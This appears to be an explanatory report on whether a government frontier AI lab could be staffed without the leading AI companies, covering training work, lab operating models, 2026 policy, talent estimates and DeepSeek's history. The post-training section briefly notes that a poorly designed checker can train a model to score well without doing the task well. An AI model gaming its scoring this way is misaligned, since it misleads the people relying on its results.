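# Whether a government frontier AI lab could be staffed without the existing AI companies

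## What would a government frontier AI lab be, and who would employ its staff?

A government frontier AI lab is a proposed state-owned laboratory that would train frontier models, general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best in existence. At the end of 2026, a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead in training these models, and no state laboratory is among the leaders. Supporters of a public lab want a government to be able to build the technology itself instead of buying it. The usual objection is that those companies (the incumbents) employ nearly everyone with experience of the work, so the government would end up hiring an incumbent to run its lab.

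To judge that objection, one needs to know what the staff would do all day and whose employees they could be.

### What the staff would do

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers find parameter values that work.

A model is trained on text, code and other records, much of it from the web. A data team gathers this material, removes duplicates and junk, checks the rights to use it and decides how much of each kind to include. The mixture affects what the model is good at, so the team has to test candidate mixtures on small models. The work takes engineers who can process enormous files and researchers who can judge which data helps.

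The next step is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The closer *p* is to zero, the more that token adds to the loss. After each batch of text, the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

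As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters the model uses on each token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. One AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 950 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would take about five weeks if they worked as a single machine.

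Keeping the chips working as a single machine takes specialist engineers. They split the network across the chips, write the low-level code that keeps each chip busy, and restart the run from a saved copy when hardware fails, which happens often at this scale. Other researchers plan the run. Even a rich organisation can afford only a few full-size attempts, so the researchers train a series of small models of increasing size, fit a curve that relates loss to computing power, and extrapolate from it to choose the settings for the full-size model.

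Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant or agent, starting with worked examples for the model to imitate. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training program makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker might be a set of software tests, a known answer to a maths problem, or a second model applying a written marking scheme. A lab needs reinforcement learning researchers for this, engineers to build the practice environments, and subject experts to write the tasks and marking schemes. It also needs people to read a large number of attempts, because a poorly designed checker trains the model to score well rather than to do the task well.

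Throughout this work, testers measure the model on tasks kept out of the training data and look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. The testers include statisticians, security specialists and safety researchers.

Many of these people need not come from an AI company. A chemist can write a marking scheme for chemistry problems, and public supercomputing centres already employ people who run very large machines. The Department of Energy (2026), in a call for contributors to a family of open scientific models, asked universities, national laboratories and companies for pretraining text, expert demonstrations, reinforcement learning tasks and held-out tests, and for scientists to review the models' behaviour. People who have planned and rescued a very large training run, or made reinforcement learning work at scale, will probably be harder to find.

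### Whose employees they would be

A lab's operator is the organisation that runs it day to day and employs its staff. The United States has three established forms of public laboratory, which differ mainly in who the operator is.

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who sets their pay | Who directs the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-operated lab | The government | Congress and federal personnel rules | Federal managers | National Energy Technology Laboratory |
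| GOCO lab (government-owned, contractor-operated) | A contractor | The contractor, within limits that the department approves | The department sets missions and budgets; the contractor's managers run the work | Los Alamos National Laboratory, under Triad National Security |
| FFRDC (federally funded research and development center) | The university, nonprofit or company that runs it | That organisation, within federal limits on the costs it can charge | A federal sponsor agrees the programme; the operator chooses people and methods | Lincoln Laboratory, under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |

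"GOCO" describes who owns a site and who runs it, while "FFRDC" is a status under federal purchasing rules. Both labels apply to most of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos. The department operates only one of the 17 itself, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

FFRDC status gives an operator access to sensitive government and commercial data that ordinary contractors do not get. In return, the operator must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its position to compete with private firms. A company that sells its own frontier models to the same agencies would struggle to meet these conditions, which is one reason to consider a university or nonprofit first.

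A lab's operator can also change while its workforce stays. Triad, a partnership of two university systems and the nonprofit Battelle, took over Los Alamos from another contractor in 2018, and most of the scientists kept their jobs under the new employer. Who can do the work at a GOCO lab is therefore a separate question from who should hold the contract, although the usual objection conflates them.

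### What "without the existing companies" could mean

The main question is whether a government could set up a frontier lab that no existing AI company operates. The objection is that it could not. The dispute is about control, meaning who hires and fires staff, who manages the researchers, and whose commercial interests influence the lab's decisions.

"Without the existing AI companies" could instead mean that the lab hires nobody from them. That is a far stricter requirement, and it is hard to see why a government would impose it. New AI companies routinely recruit from older ones. Even if the lab employed 50 former OpenAI researchers, its own operator would still control it.

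On a third reading, "without the existing AI companies" means without their models and tools. Researchers now write much of their code with commercial AI systems, and a lab could train its model partly on another model's outputs. A public lab with its own operator and staff might therefore still slow down badly if a company cut off its access.

A lab can depend on the existing AI companies for people and tools even if none of them operates it. For example, a university could run a lab full of former Google researchers who write their code with an Anthropic model.

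Relying on a company's tools can give that company a good deal of leverage over a government body it doesn't run, as the Pentagon found in 2026. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that even starting to replace the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

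### American policy in 2026

Under official policy, agencies may develop their own AI, but buying it is preferred. President Donald Trump set out this policy in June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers defence and intelligence. Agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may use a customised one or "develop AI technologies internally". Trump also ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities and a reserve of outside experts.

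An agency that wanted to train a frontier model could cite that permission, but it would depend on Congress for money because the memorandum has no budget of its own. Trump responded to the Anthropic problem by requiring agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can switch off or degrade a system the military depends on. He did not order the government to build its own model. In May, DefenseScoop (2026) had already reported agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put frontier AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

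The large civilian programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In July, the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in science, to come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

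Most of Genesis applies AI to particular scientific problems. The first year's 297 projects appear in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The title says "super intelligence" because Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term for AI, and the new name marks no technical milestone, as Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Fermilab, a physics laboratory, leads work on designing chips for extreme cold and radiation, and MIT leads a project in particle physics. Twelve of the larger awards share $159 million, or about $13 million each, far less than a frontier training run costs.

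One part of Genesis does involve training a large model. In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative for open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The first is Genesis-Science-1, on which the department's partner is Arcee, a small American company. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company secured the computing power and handles both training and post-training, while government-funded scientists choose the problems, supply data and practice environments, and test the results. Arcee said the model would be in the trillion-parameter class and released by the end of 2026.

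So the department kept the work its scientists know and bought in the rest. This is only weak evidence that the national laboratories lack people who can train such a model, though they may. Arcee already had a 400-billion-parameter model and was building its successor, so going to Arcee would have been quicker even for a department with the right staff. Arcee is also not an incumbent, so the government has at least one alternative to the incumbents when it needs a model-builder. Reflection AI, another young American company, is a second alternative and is to supply models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

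OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the firms contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis consortium, according to Wilkinson (2026), *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. None of them runs a national laboratory, but the laboratories use their tools, so Genesis has the third kind of dependence on these companies without the first.

A separate debate concerns public ownership of the existing companies. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Days earlier Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in shares, with voting rights and board seats for the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, described both, along with an earlier proposal for a public wealth fund by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief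 executive. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, attacked the idea as nationalisation. A public shareholding would not resolve the staffing question, because the same companies would still employ the same researchers.

### Has any government committed to training a frontier model itself?

None of the American, EU or British programmes made public by early December 2026 commits a government to training a frontier model with its own employees. A classified programme to do so could exist.

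Some outlets reported in March that the Pentagon was building its own models, based on Stanley's remark that it was pursuing several large language models for "government-owned environments". That phrase specifies where the models would run but not who would train them. The candidates in eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* were OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok.

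The European Union has gone further in one respect by explicitly promising public support for a frontier model. In February the Commission opened a competition to fund a single project to train one (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium's open model is to cover all 24 official EU languages and, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*, have more than 400 billion parameters. Companies will therefore train the model with public funding. On size alone, it is doubtful that the model will count as frontier by the time it exists, because Arcee, a small firm, already has one with about that many parameters.

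Britain's efforts are smaller. The government is putting up to £40 million over six years, or under £7 million a year, into a new AI research lab, plus computing time, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation*. No existing AI company will run the lab, but Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, chairs the panel judging the applications and so helps to choose its staff. The government is also providing computing power to the start-up Cosine, which plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign entirely in Britain, according to TelcoTitans' *BT gets in on sovereign frontier AI*.

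The closest thing to a new public frontier lab is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven countries back it. It will be a nonprofit with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and it should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The private money comes to €160 million a year, whereas OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 alone, according to internal projections that Lichtenberg cited. EFAI's stated purpose is to "work on frontier AI models", and it could do a lot of useful work on them without training one.

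## Why do many people think only the existing AI companies could run one?

Governments that want frontier models have so far bought them or paid companies to train them. A common explanation is that a government could not find the staff to do anything else. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Training a frontier model depends on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain by doing the work and that nobody has fully written down.
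2. Almost everyone who has this knowledge works at a few companies.
3. A public lab could not hire enough of these people.
4. It could not train replacements in time.
5. Therefore a government that wants a frontier lab has to contract one of those companies to run it.

Each of the first four steps rules out one way to staff a lab without an incumbent. If frontier training were fully documented, a lab could hire good engineers to follow the documents. If many experienced people worked elsewhere, the lab could hire them. The other two ways are to recruit the incumbents' staff, or to hire able newcomers and wait for them to learn. A government needs only one of these to work, so the conclusion depends on all four steps being true.

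The view also depends on how soon the lab must be running. Two people could agree on every fact about training researchers and still disagree about the conclusion if one wants a lab within a year and the other can wait five. A government that could not staff a lab itself might also contract a smaller model-builder, as the Department of Energy did when it chose Arcee, so the view assumes that smaller firms lack the knowledge too.

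The five steps leave out who holds the knowledge, which matters most. If researchers carry it in their heads, one who leaves Google for a lab run by a university still knows how to rescue a failing training run. It would then not follow that the government has to contract an incumbent, because it could also hire such people directly. Whether the lab got enough of them would depend on pay, security clearances and how attractive the work was, and a government has some control over all of those.

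Suppose instead that the knowledge exists only in the company as a whole, spread across teams that have worked together for years, internal software, records of failed experiments and data from millions of users. A public lab could then hire 300 excellent people and still fail. This argument would hold even if every researcher were willing to move.

### Does the knowledge belong to the companies?

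The fullest case that only the existing AI companies could run a government frontier lab comes from *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. The essay is about what would happen if the US government used legal force to take control of a company like Anthropic. But most of its reasons for expecting a takeover to go badly are also reasons why a lab is hard to copy.

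According to jhallard, a frontier lab has no recipe to follow, unlike a steel mill. Researchers choose some settings for a large run by guesswork, and the run may go surprisingly well or badly for reasons they have to work out afterwards. Choices also build on each other. OpenAI's early work on reasoning models was still giving it an edge on maths and science tests in early 2026. A company that chooses a sparse design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters on each token, builds its hardware and its staff's skills around that design, which affects what it can try a year later. An outsider can see which choices worked but has no record of the failures.

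Expertise is also divided among specialists. One researcher understands reinforcement learning, and another understands the numerical errors that can ruin a long training run. The essay by jhallard compares such a group to a professional sports team. Some combinations of researchers and managers produce leading models, while others with equally impressive members do not. The essay cites Meta, which assembled a costly group by recruiting heavily from OpenAI and DeepMind but had not regained a place among the leaders.

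jhallard puts particular weight on speed of iteration, the time it takes to get a research idea into the next model. The companies' models overtake each other within weeks, so a lab that takes twice as long over each round will fall behind however good its ideas are. Speed depends partly on internal tools and partly on habits, such as quick informal communication and a willingness to work late, which are hard to write into an employment contract.

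The rest of the argument is about customers. People choose the products with the best models, and the company learns from their use where its model fails and which answers they prefer. It uses those records in post-training. Customers also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Because most of the daily work inside a lab is writing software, a company with a better coding model can build its next model faster. jhallard cites reports that xAI staff wrote code with Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic cut them off.

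A new public lab would start with no users and no records of product use, since the existing records belong to the companies. That would hurt a lab trying to build the best general assistant or coding agent. It would matter less for a lab that worked on science or intelligence analysis, where the people who can give useful feedback already work for the government or on its grants. The Department of Energy is collecting some of that feedback for Genesis-Science-1. A public lab would also depend less on revenue, because the legislature would fund it. It could buy access to a coding model, although the supplier might cut it off, as Anthropic did with xAI.

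A lab starting from nothing does lose time, and one project gives a rough idea of how much. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, from the language-model newsletter Interconnects, describes how the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The work took from mid-July to 21 November 2024. The newsletter estimates that a team that had been doing nothing else all year would have finished about a month sooner, which is roughly a quarter of the time taken. Tülu 3 had just over 20 authors and started from Meta's pretrained models, so a lab building a frontier model from scratch should expect to lose much more than a month.

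A team's chemistry belongs to its members, and they can leave together. jhallard points out that Anthropic began when senior OpenAI employees left over disagreements about safety. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the staff threatened to leave en masse and got him back. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites the episode to argue that the technical staff hold the power in these companies. Such a threat works only if the board believes the company is worth little without its people.

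The scenario in jhallard's essay supports the same view. The government forces a company to remove safeguards from a model. Three or four senior people resign over a month, managers have to reorganise their teams, and work slows across the company. The events are invented, but if a few resignations could do so much damage, the people who resigned must have carried much of the knowledge in their heads. jhallard calls AI talent "extremely mobile" because researchers in California have no non-compete agreements to stop them joining a rival. jhallard also imagines a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, but adds that automation may weaken their position.

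If that is right, contracting an existing AI company to get its researchers is riskier than it looks, because they could leave if they dislike the work. A willing contractor would be in a better position than the coerced company in the essay, but its staff would be just as free to leave.

The companies own their usage data and internal tools, but most of the know-how belongs to people, especially groups who are used to working together. A public lab would therefore do better to recruit whole teams than individuals.

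### How concentrated are the people?

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Universities made one on their own and five more with companies. The chapter uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand.

But industry is a much broader group than the incumbents. OpenAI made 19 of the models, Google 12 and Anthropic 7, or 40% of the total. Alibaba made 11, and the list also includes the South Korean company LG and several Chinese start-ups. "Notable" is also a looser standard than "frontier", because Epoch AI includes some models for their historical significance or high citation rates. jhallard counts only three or four private organisations at the frontier. The Stanford HAI figures are good evidence that universities and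 public bodies do little of this work, but weaker evidence that only a few firms can do it.

The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye writes in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to DeepMind and OpenAI. That supports the claim that few people have the know-how. But the other teams got started because people left those two companies and took what they knew with them.

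Nobody seems to have counted the people who could build a frontier model. The figure of fewer than 1,000 worldwide comes from The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), an interview with Naveen Rao, then vice president of AI at the data company Databricks. The interviewer suggested the number by asking whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and Rao answered "Yeah". Rao meant top researchers. He said the supply of people who could build and manage the infrastructure was growing, but finding a top researcher was "like looking for LeBron James".

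Other guesses vary enormously. The Brookings commentary, from early 2025, cites a technologist's remark that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number had since grown. Eight sources gave Reuters figures ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand, in a story the Gulf Times carried. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Altman thought OpenAI could probably find "many thousands" of suitable people, and that tens or even hundreds of thousands in the world were capable of the work.

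Meta was offering Altman's staff enormous sums that summer, so it suited him to suggest that many other people could do their jobs. He also meant people with the ability to do the work, many of whom have never done it, while the low figures are for people who have already built a leading model or contributed something crucial to one.

Payrolls suggest that well over 1,000 people now have some direct experience. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the number from the company's registration filing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. In July, Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026) still put the company at roughly 4,500.

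These totals include sales, legal and support staff. If a quarter of the 9,800 people at the two companies worked on building models, that would be about 2,450 people, not counting those at Google, Meta or xAI. The quarter is a guess, but even a tenth would be nearly 1,000. Most of these people will know one part of the process well, and few could plan a whole training run.

### How many of them would a public lab need?

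Take an illustrative public lab with 1,000 staff, of whom 300 are core researchers and engineers. Is 300 enough to train a frontier model?

A staff the size of the illustrative lab's would have been enough in 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic were at or near the frontier with about as many core staff or fewer. OpenAI had 375 employees of all kinds that February, a month before it released GPT-4, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 that year, when it released its first Claude models.

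Training has become more elaborate since then, and a lab now needs more people to build practice environments and tests. But the central group seems to have stayed small. Interconnects, drawing on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs, lists keeping this group small first among the habits of teams that regularly ship leading models. Only a few people can make the final decisions about a model's architecture and data, because those choices affect each other and a larger group would get in the way. Teams that gather data or write evaluations are much easier to enlarge.

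So 300 is a reasonable assumption for a lab that makes one family of models and has no products to sell, though the real number could be anywhere from 150 to 600. A lab that tried to match everything OpenAI offers would need many more.

Only some of the lab's 300 staff need to be able to plan a frontier run. If all of them did, the lab would have to hire almost a third of a world supply of under 1,000, which is hopeless. If it needs 30 such people, it would have to hire 3% of a pool of 1,000, or rather more after excluding people who live in China or would never work for a government. The other 270 could be a mix of people who have worked on one part of a frontier model and capable engineers who have not. If half of them, 135 people, came from the 2,450 estimated above, the lab would be hiring between 5% and 6% of that group. Both targets are ambitious for a new employer but not absurd.

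### Would they move?

Researchers do change jobs. Many of OpenAI's technical staff used to work at Google, DeepMind, Nvidia or Meta, according to Palazzolo. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described a run of departures, including those of John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who left Google for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who left Google for OpenAI about two years after Google had hired him back. Rao had told The Verge in 2024 that rehiring Shazeer showed how hard such people were to find.

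Start-ups also struggle to keep researchers. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Meta, too, soon lost several of the researchers it had recruited at great expense.

Axios gives examples but no rate, so we can't tell what share of researchers move in a year. Famous people's moves make the news, and thousands of others may be staying where they are. Still, the companies would be unlikely to compete so fiercely for individuals if their knowledge were useless outside their old teams. Rao told The Verge that a programmer from his earlier start-up, Nervana, had moved to OpenAI, and that every answer from an OpenAI model now ran through that programmer's code.

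This does not show that researchers would move to a government lab. The people Axios names mostly went to other leading companies, and Weng went from a start-up back to an established company. Researchers told Axios that, besides money, they care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A public lab could offer those if the government bought enough chips and left the researchers alone. But it could not offer the pre-IPO shares in OpenAI or Anthropic that some researchers want. Others expect AI to take over much of their work and want to earn as much as they can before it does, so a secure career on a modest salary would have little appeal for them.

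Recruiting from companies can also lead to lawsuits. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. A public lab that hired whole teams from one company would run a similar risk and need strict rules about what recruits may bring with them.

Staff move between employers, so their knowledge can leave the companies. This undermines one reason for thinking that a public lab could not hire enough people, though the lab might still be unable to make them a good enough offer.

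### Could a lab train its own people in time?

There are plenty of well-educated candidates. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identified about 2,000 AI scientists whose citation records put them in roughly the top 0.2% of their fields, and traced some 22,000 of their graduate students and postdocs who looked for work in the United States. The largest technology companies had not hired a disproportionate share of these graduates, who were spread across many industries.

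The 22,000 people Baviskar and colleagues counted come from ten fields, including robotics and information retrieval, and the data are preliminary. Many of them will never have trained a large language model, but they could learn to, and a lab with a few years to spare would be looking for people like that.

Newcomers could learn part of the job from published methods. Interconnects estimates that two to four focused engineers could now apply an approach like Tülu 3's, and that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. But the leading companies are documenting less of their work. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, according to Stanford HAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of the training data for several of their largest models. Newcomers would have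 to learn the rest from experienced colleagues or by making mistakes on expensive hardware.

People seem to learn quickly when they work with experienced colleagues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. If so, about half the staff arrived during 2026, and the company kept producing leading models. The estimate covers the whole company, and any firm that hires so fast will have a low median. The researchers who plan the training runs have probably been there much longer, and many of the recruits will have learned the work at another AI company. Even so, an experienced core seems able to absorb many new colleagues in under a year, but a public lab would have to find such a core first.

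People may also have fewer places to learn the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring as its staff handed more work to AI agents. Fewer junior jobs would mean fewer experienced people in a few years, but because total hiring is growing fast, the number of junior hires could still be rising. The paper also found that hiring managers were putting more emphasis on judgement and autonomy relative to technical expertise. If this reflects what the work now requires, strong candidates from outside the industry are at less of a disadvantage than before.

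### What did forecasters expect?

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 11 people a related question in a three-hour online workshop. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) reports the results. Six participants were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on American AI policy whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

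The participants had to assume that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States builds the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They then estimated the probability that a government-led project builds it. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when development starts and stops and acquires the finished model.

The workshop used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants wrote down their own estimates and reasons, read everyone else's, looked at historical data, argued about their differences and estimated again. They did not have to agree, and the organisers averaged the final estimates.

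The average was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts were more inclined to expect a government-led project than the forecasters, at 40% against 28%. The 34% breaks down into five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Average probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more labs in a consortium | 14% |
| One company does the work under a voluntary contract | 9% |
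| A single government lab does the work from start to finish | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to do the work | 3% |

Historical data suggested a higher total. The organisers compiled 35 earlier American innovations in five categories, and the share that the government led ranged from 23% for past AI systems to 78% for megaprojects. A simple statistical model that weighted the categories equally put the probability at 59%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing these data, most of them only slightly.

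Those who thought a government-led project more likely pointed to competition with China and the government's record of backing risky technology. Four participants thought the government would prefer to leave the work to companies, partly because it lacks in-house expertise. Four expected the system to arrive too soon for a slow-moving government, and three thought the government would acquire the system once a company had built it.

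On the government lab, four participants said that public labs were far behind the companies in computing power and "especially talent", and might not catch up in time. The reasons for a higher figure involved drastic measures by the government, either banning private research of this kind and hiring the people who lost their jobs, or nationalising a company before the final project began.

The 4% is participants' estimate of the chance that a public lab would reach the threshold before any company, not the chance that it could find the staff. It would count as a failure if a public lab reached the threshold a month after a company did, or if no government tried to build one. Participants who expected the government not to try would give a low figure whatever they thought about recruitment.

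The categories also do not separate labs by who operates them. Anderson-Samways and Delaney included in the 4% any lab that a government agency mostly owns, even Lawrence Livermore, which a contractor runs. A government-owned lab operated by OpenAI would therefore have been included too. A public lab that did most of the work in partnership with one company would have been part of the 14% for consortia.

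Eleven people are also a small group, and their estimates differed widely. Discussion barely narrowed the differences. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies that support the accuracy of this kind of method over decades, and they warn that the true uncertainty could be even wider than the intervals suggest. Laye nevertheless concluded in the Washington Examiner that the exercise had "confirmed" that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, which is hard to reconcile with a one-in-three chance of a government-led project.

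Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude, more cautiously, that if the system arrives within a few years, the government would almost certainly have to rely heavily on private-sector talent. It would have time to build up its own only if the system arrives later. But the government would not necessarily have to rely on the companies that employ that talent now. One participant said that if the government chose a single contractor, that contractor could hire people from the other companies. A university or nonprofit running a public lab could try to do the same.

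## Have teams outside the leading companies built frontier models?

Since 2023, several teams that started outside the leading AI companies have trained models within months of the frontier. They would have failed or taken a very long time if nearly all the know-how for training frontier models were inside those companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot did it in China with few known recruits from the leading American companies. In the United States, xAI hired its founding team from those companies, and Meta tried to regain a leading position by recruiting from them at far greater expense.

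### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund already used machine learning to trade and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. DeepSeek therefore started with engineers who had run a large cluster and an owner who could wait for results, but it had never trained a leading language model.

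DeepSeek learned by building a series of models. It published one with 67 billion parameters in January 2024, followed by the larger V2 in May and V3 in December. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them on each token. In January 2025 it released R1, which it made by using reinforcement learning to train V3 to reason at length before answering.

R1 was about four months behind the best closed models, whose makers sell access but do not release the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. For R1, the gap was 130 days. OpenAI had estimated a similar lead before releasing its first reasoning model, when it told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according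 to The Washington Times (2025).

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the example run of 1.2 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, but this covers only the final run. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, cite expert estimates that DeepSeek's true computing costs were closer to half a billion dollars. A government that budgeted $5.6 million would have almost nothing for the chips and experiments that made the final run possible.

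DeepSeek has since slipped back. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its V4 Pro model in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI's method assumes that each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fits this formula to the results of many tests to give each model one overall score.

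On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only two months behind. It did worse on tests that DeepSeek had left out, including some with unpublished questions. V4 solved 44% of the tasks in CAISI's private software test, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a public set of science questions the scores were 90% and 96%. A new public lab could easily overestimate its own model in the same way, so it would need outside testers with their own questions.

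The number of researchers and engineers credited on DeepSeek's main reports rose from 105 for V2 to 148 for V3. For V4 it was nearly 300, according to TechNode (2026). All three numbers are within the illustrative lab's core staff of 300. Money became less of a constraint in 2026, when Liang led a funding round of 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), partly from the Chinese government, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). He kept full voting control.

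### Where did DeepSeek's researchers learn the work?

DeepSeek's success would be weak evidence about what newcomers can do if its staff had learned the work at OpenAI or Google. In a study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found profiles for 211 of them in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. Each profile lists the institutions a person has named on papers over the years, and from these Zegart and Johnston could reconstruct the careers of 201 people.

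Of those 201 people, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Most of the American institutions are universities. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear.

The core group of 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers were experienced researchers, though their experience was mostly in universities. Their median citation count was 501, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The OpenAI group had a much higher mean because a few of its members are very widely cited. Of the 28 core DeepSeek members whose careers are known, half had spent time outside China, and eight had been in the United States.

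A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven DeepSeek papers, up to V4, and their 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. That share was almost the same as before, although the pool had grown by more than half. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers were among the 145. The median author's citations rose from 249 to 681, partly because many researchers had cited DeepSeek's own work.

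These records are unreliable for individuals because many Chinese researchers share a name, and OpenAlex can merge two of them into one profile. The list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. OpenAlex also seems to have the wrong Liang Wenfeng. The study shows him moving back and forth between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder studied at Zhejiang University and built his fund in China. Errors like these would make the authors look more international and more experienced than they were.

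Other errors run the opposite way. An internship that led to no publication doesn't appear in OpenAlex. A student who trained at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, could count as never having left China. An author list also can't show who planned a training run or fixed it when it failed. V3's 197 authors include 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance.

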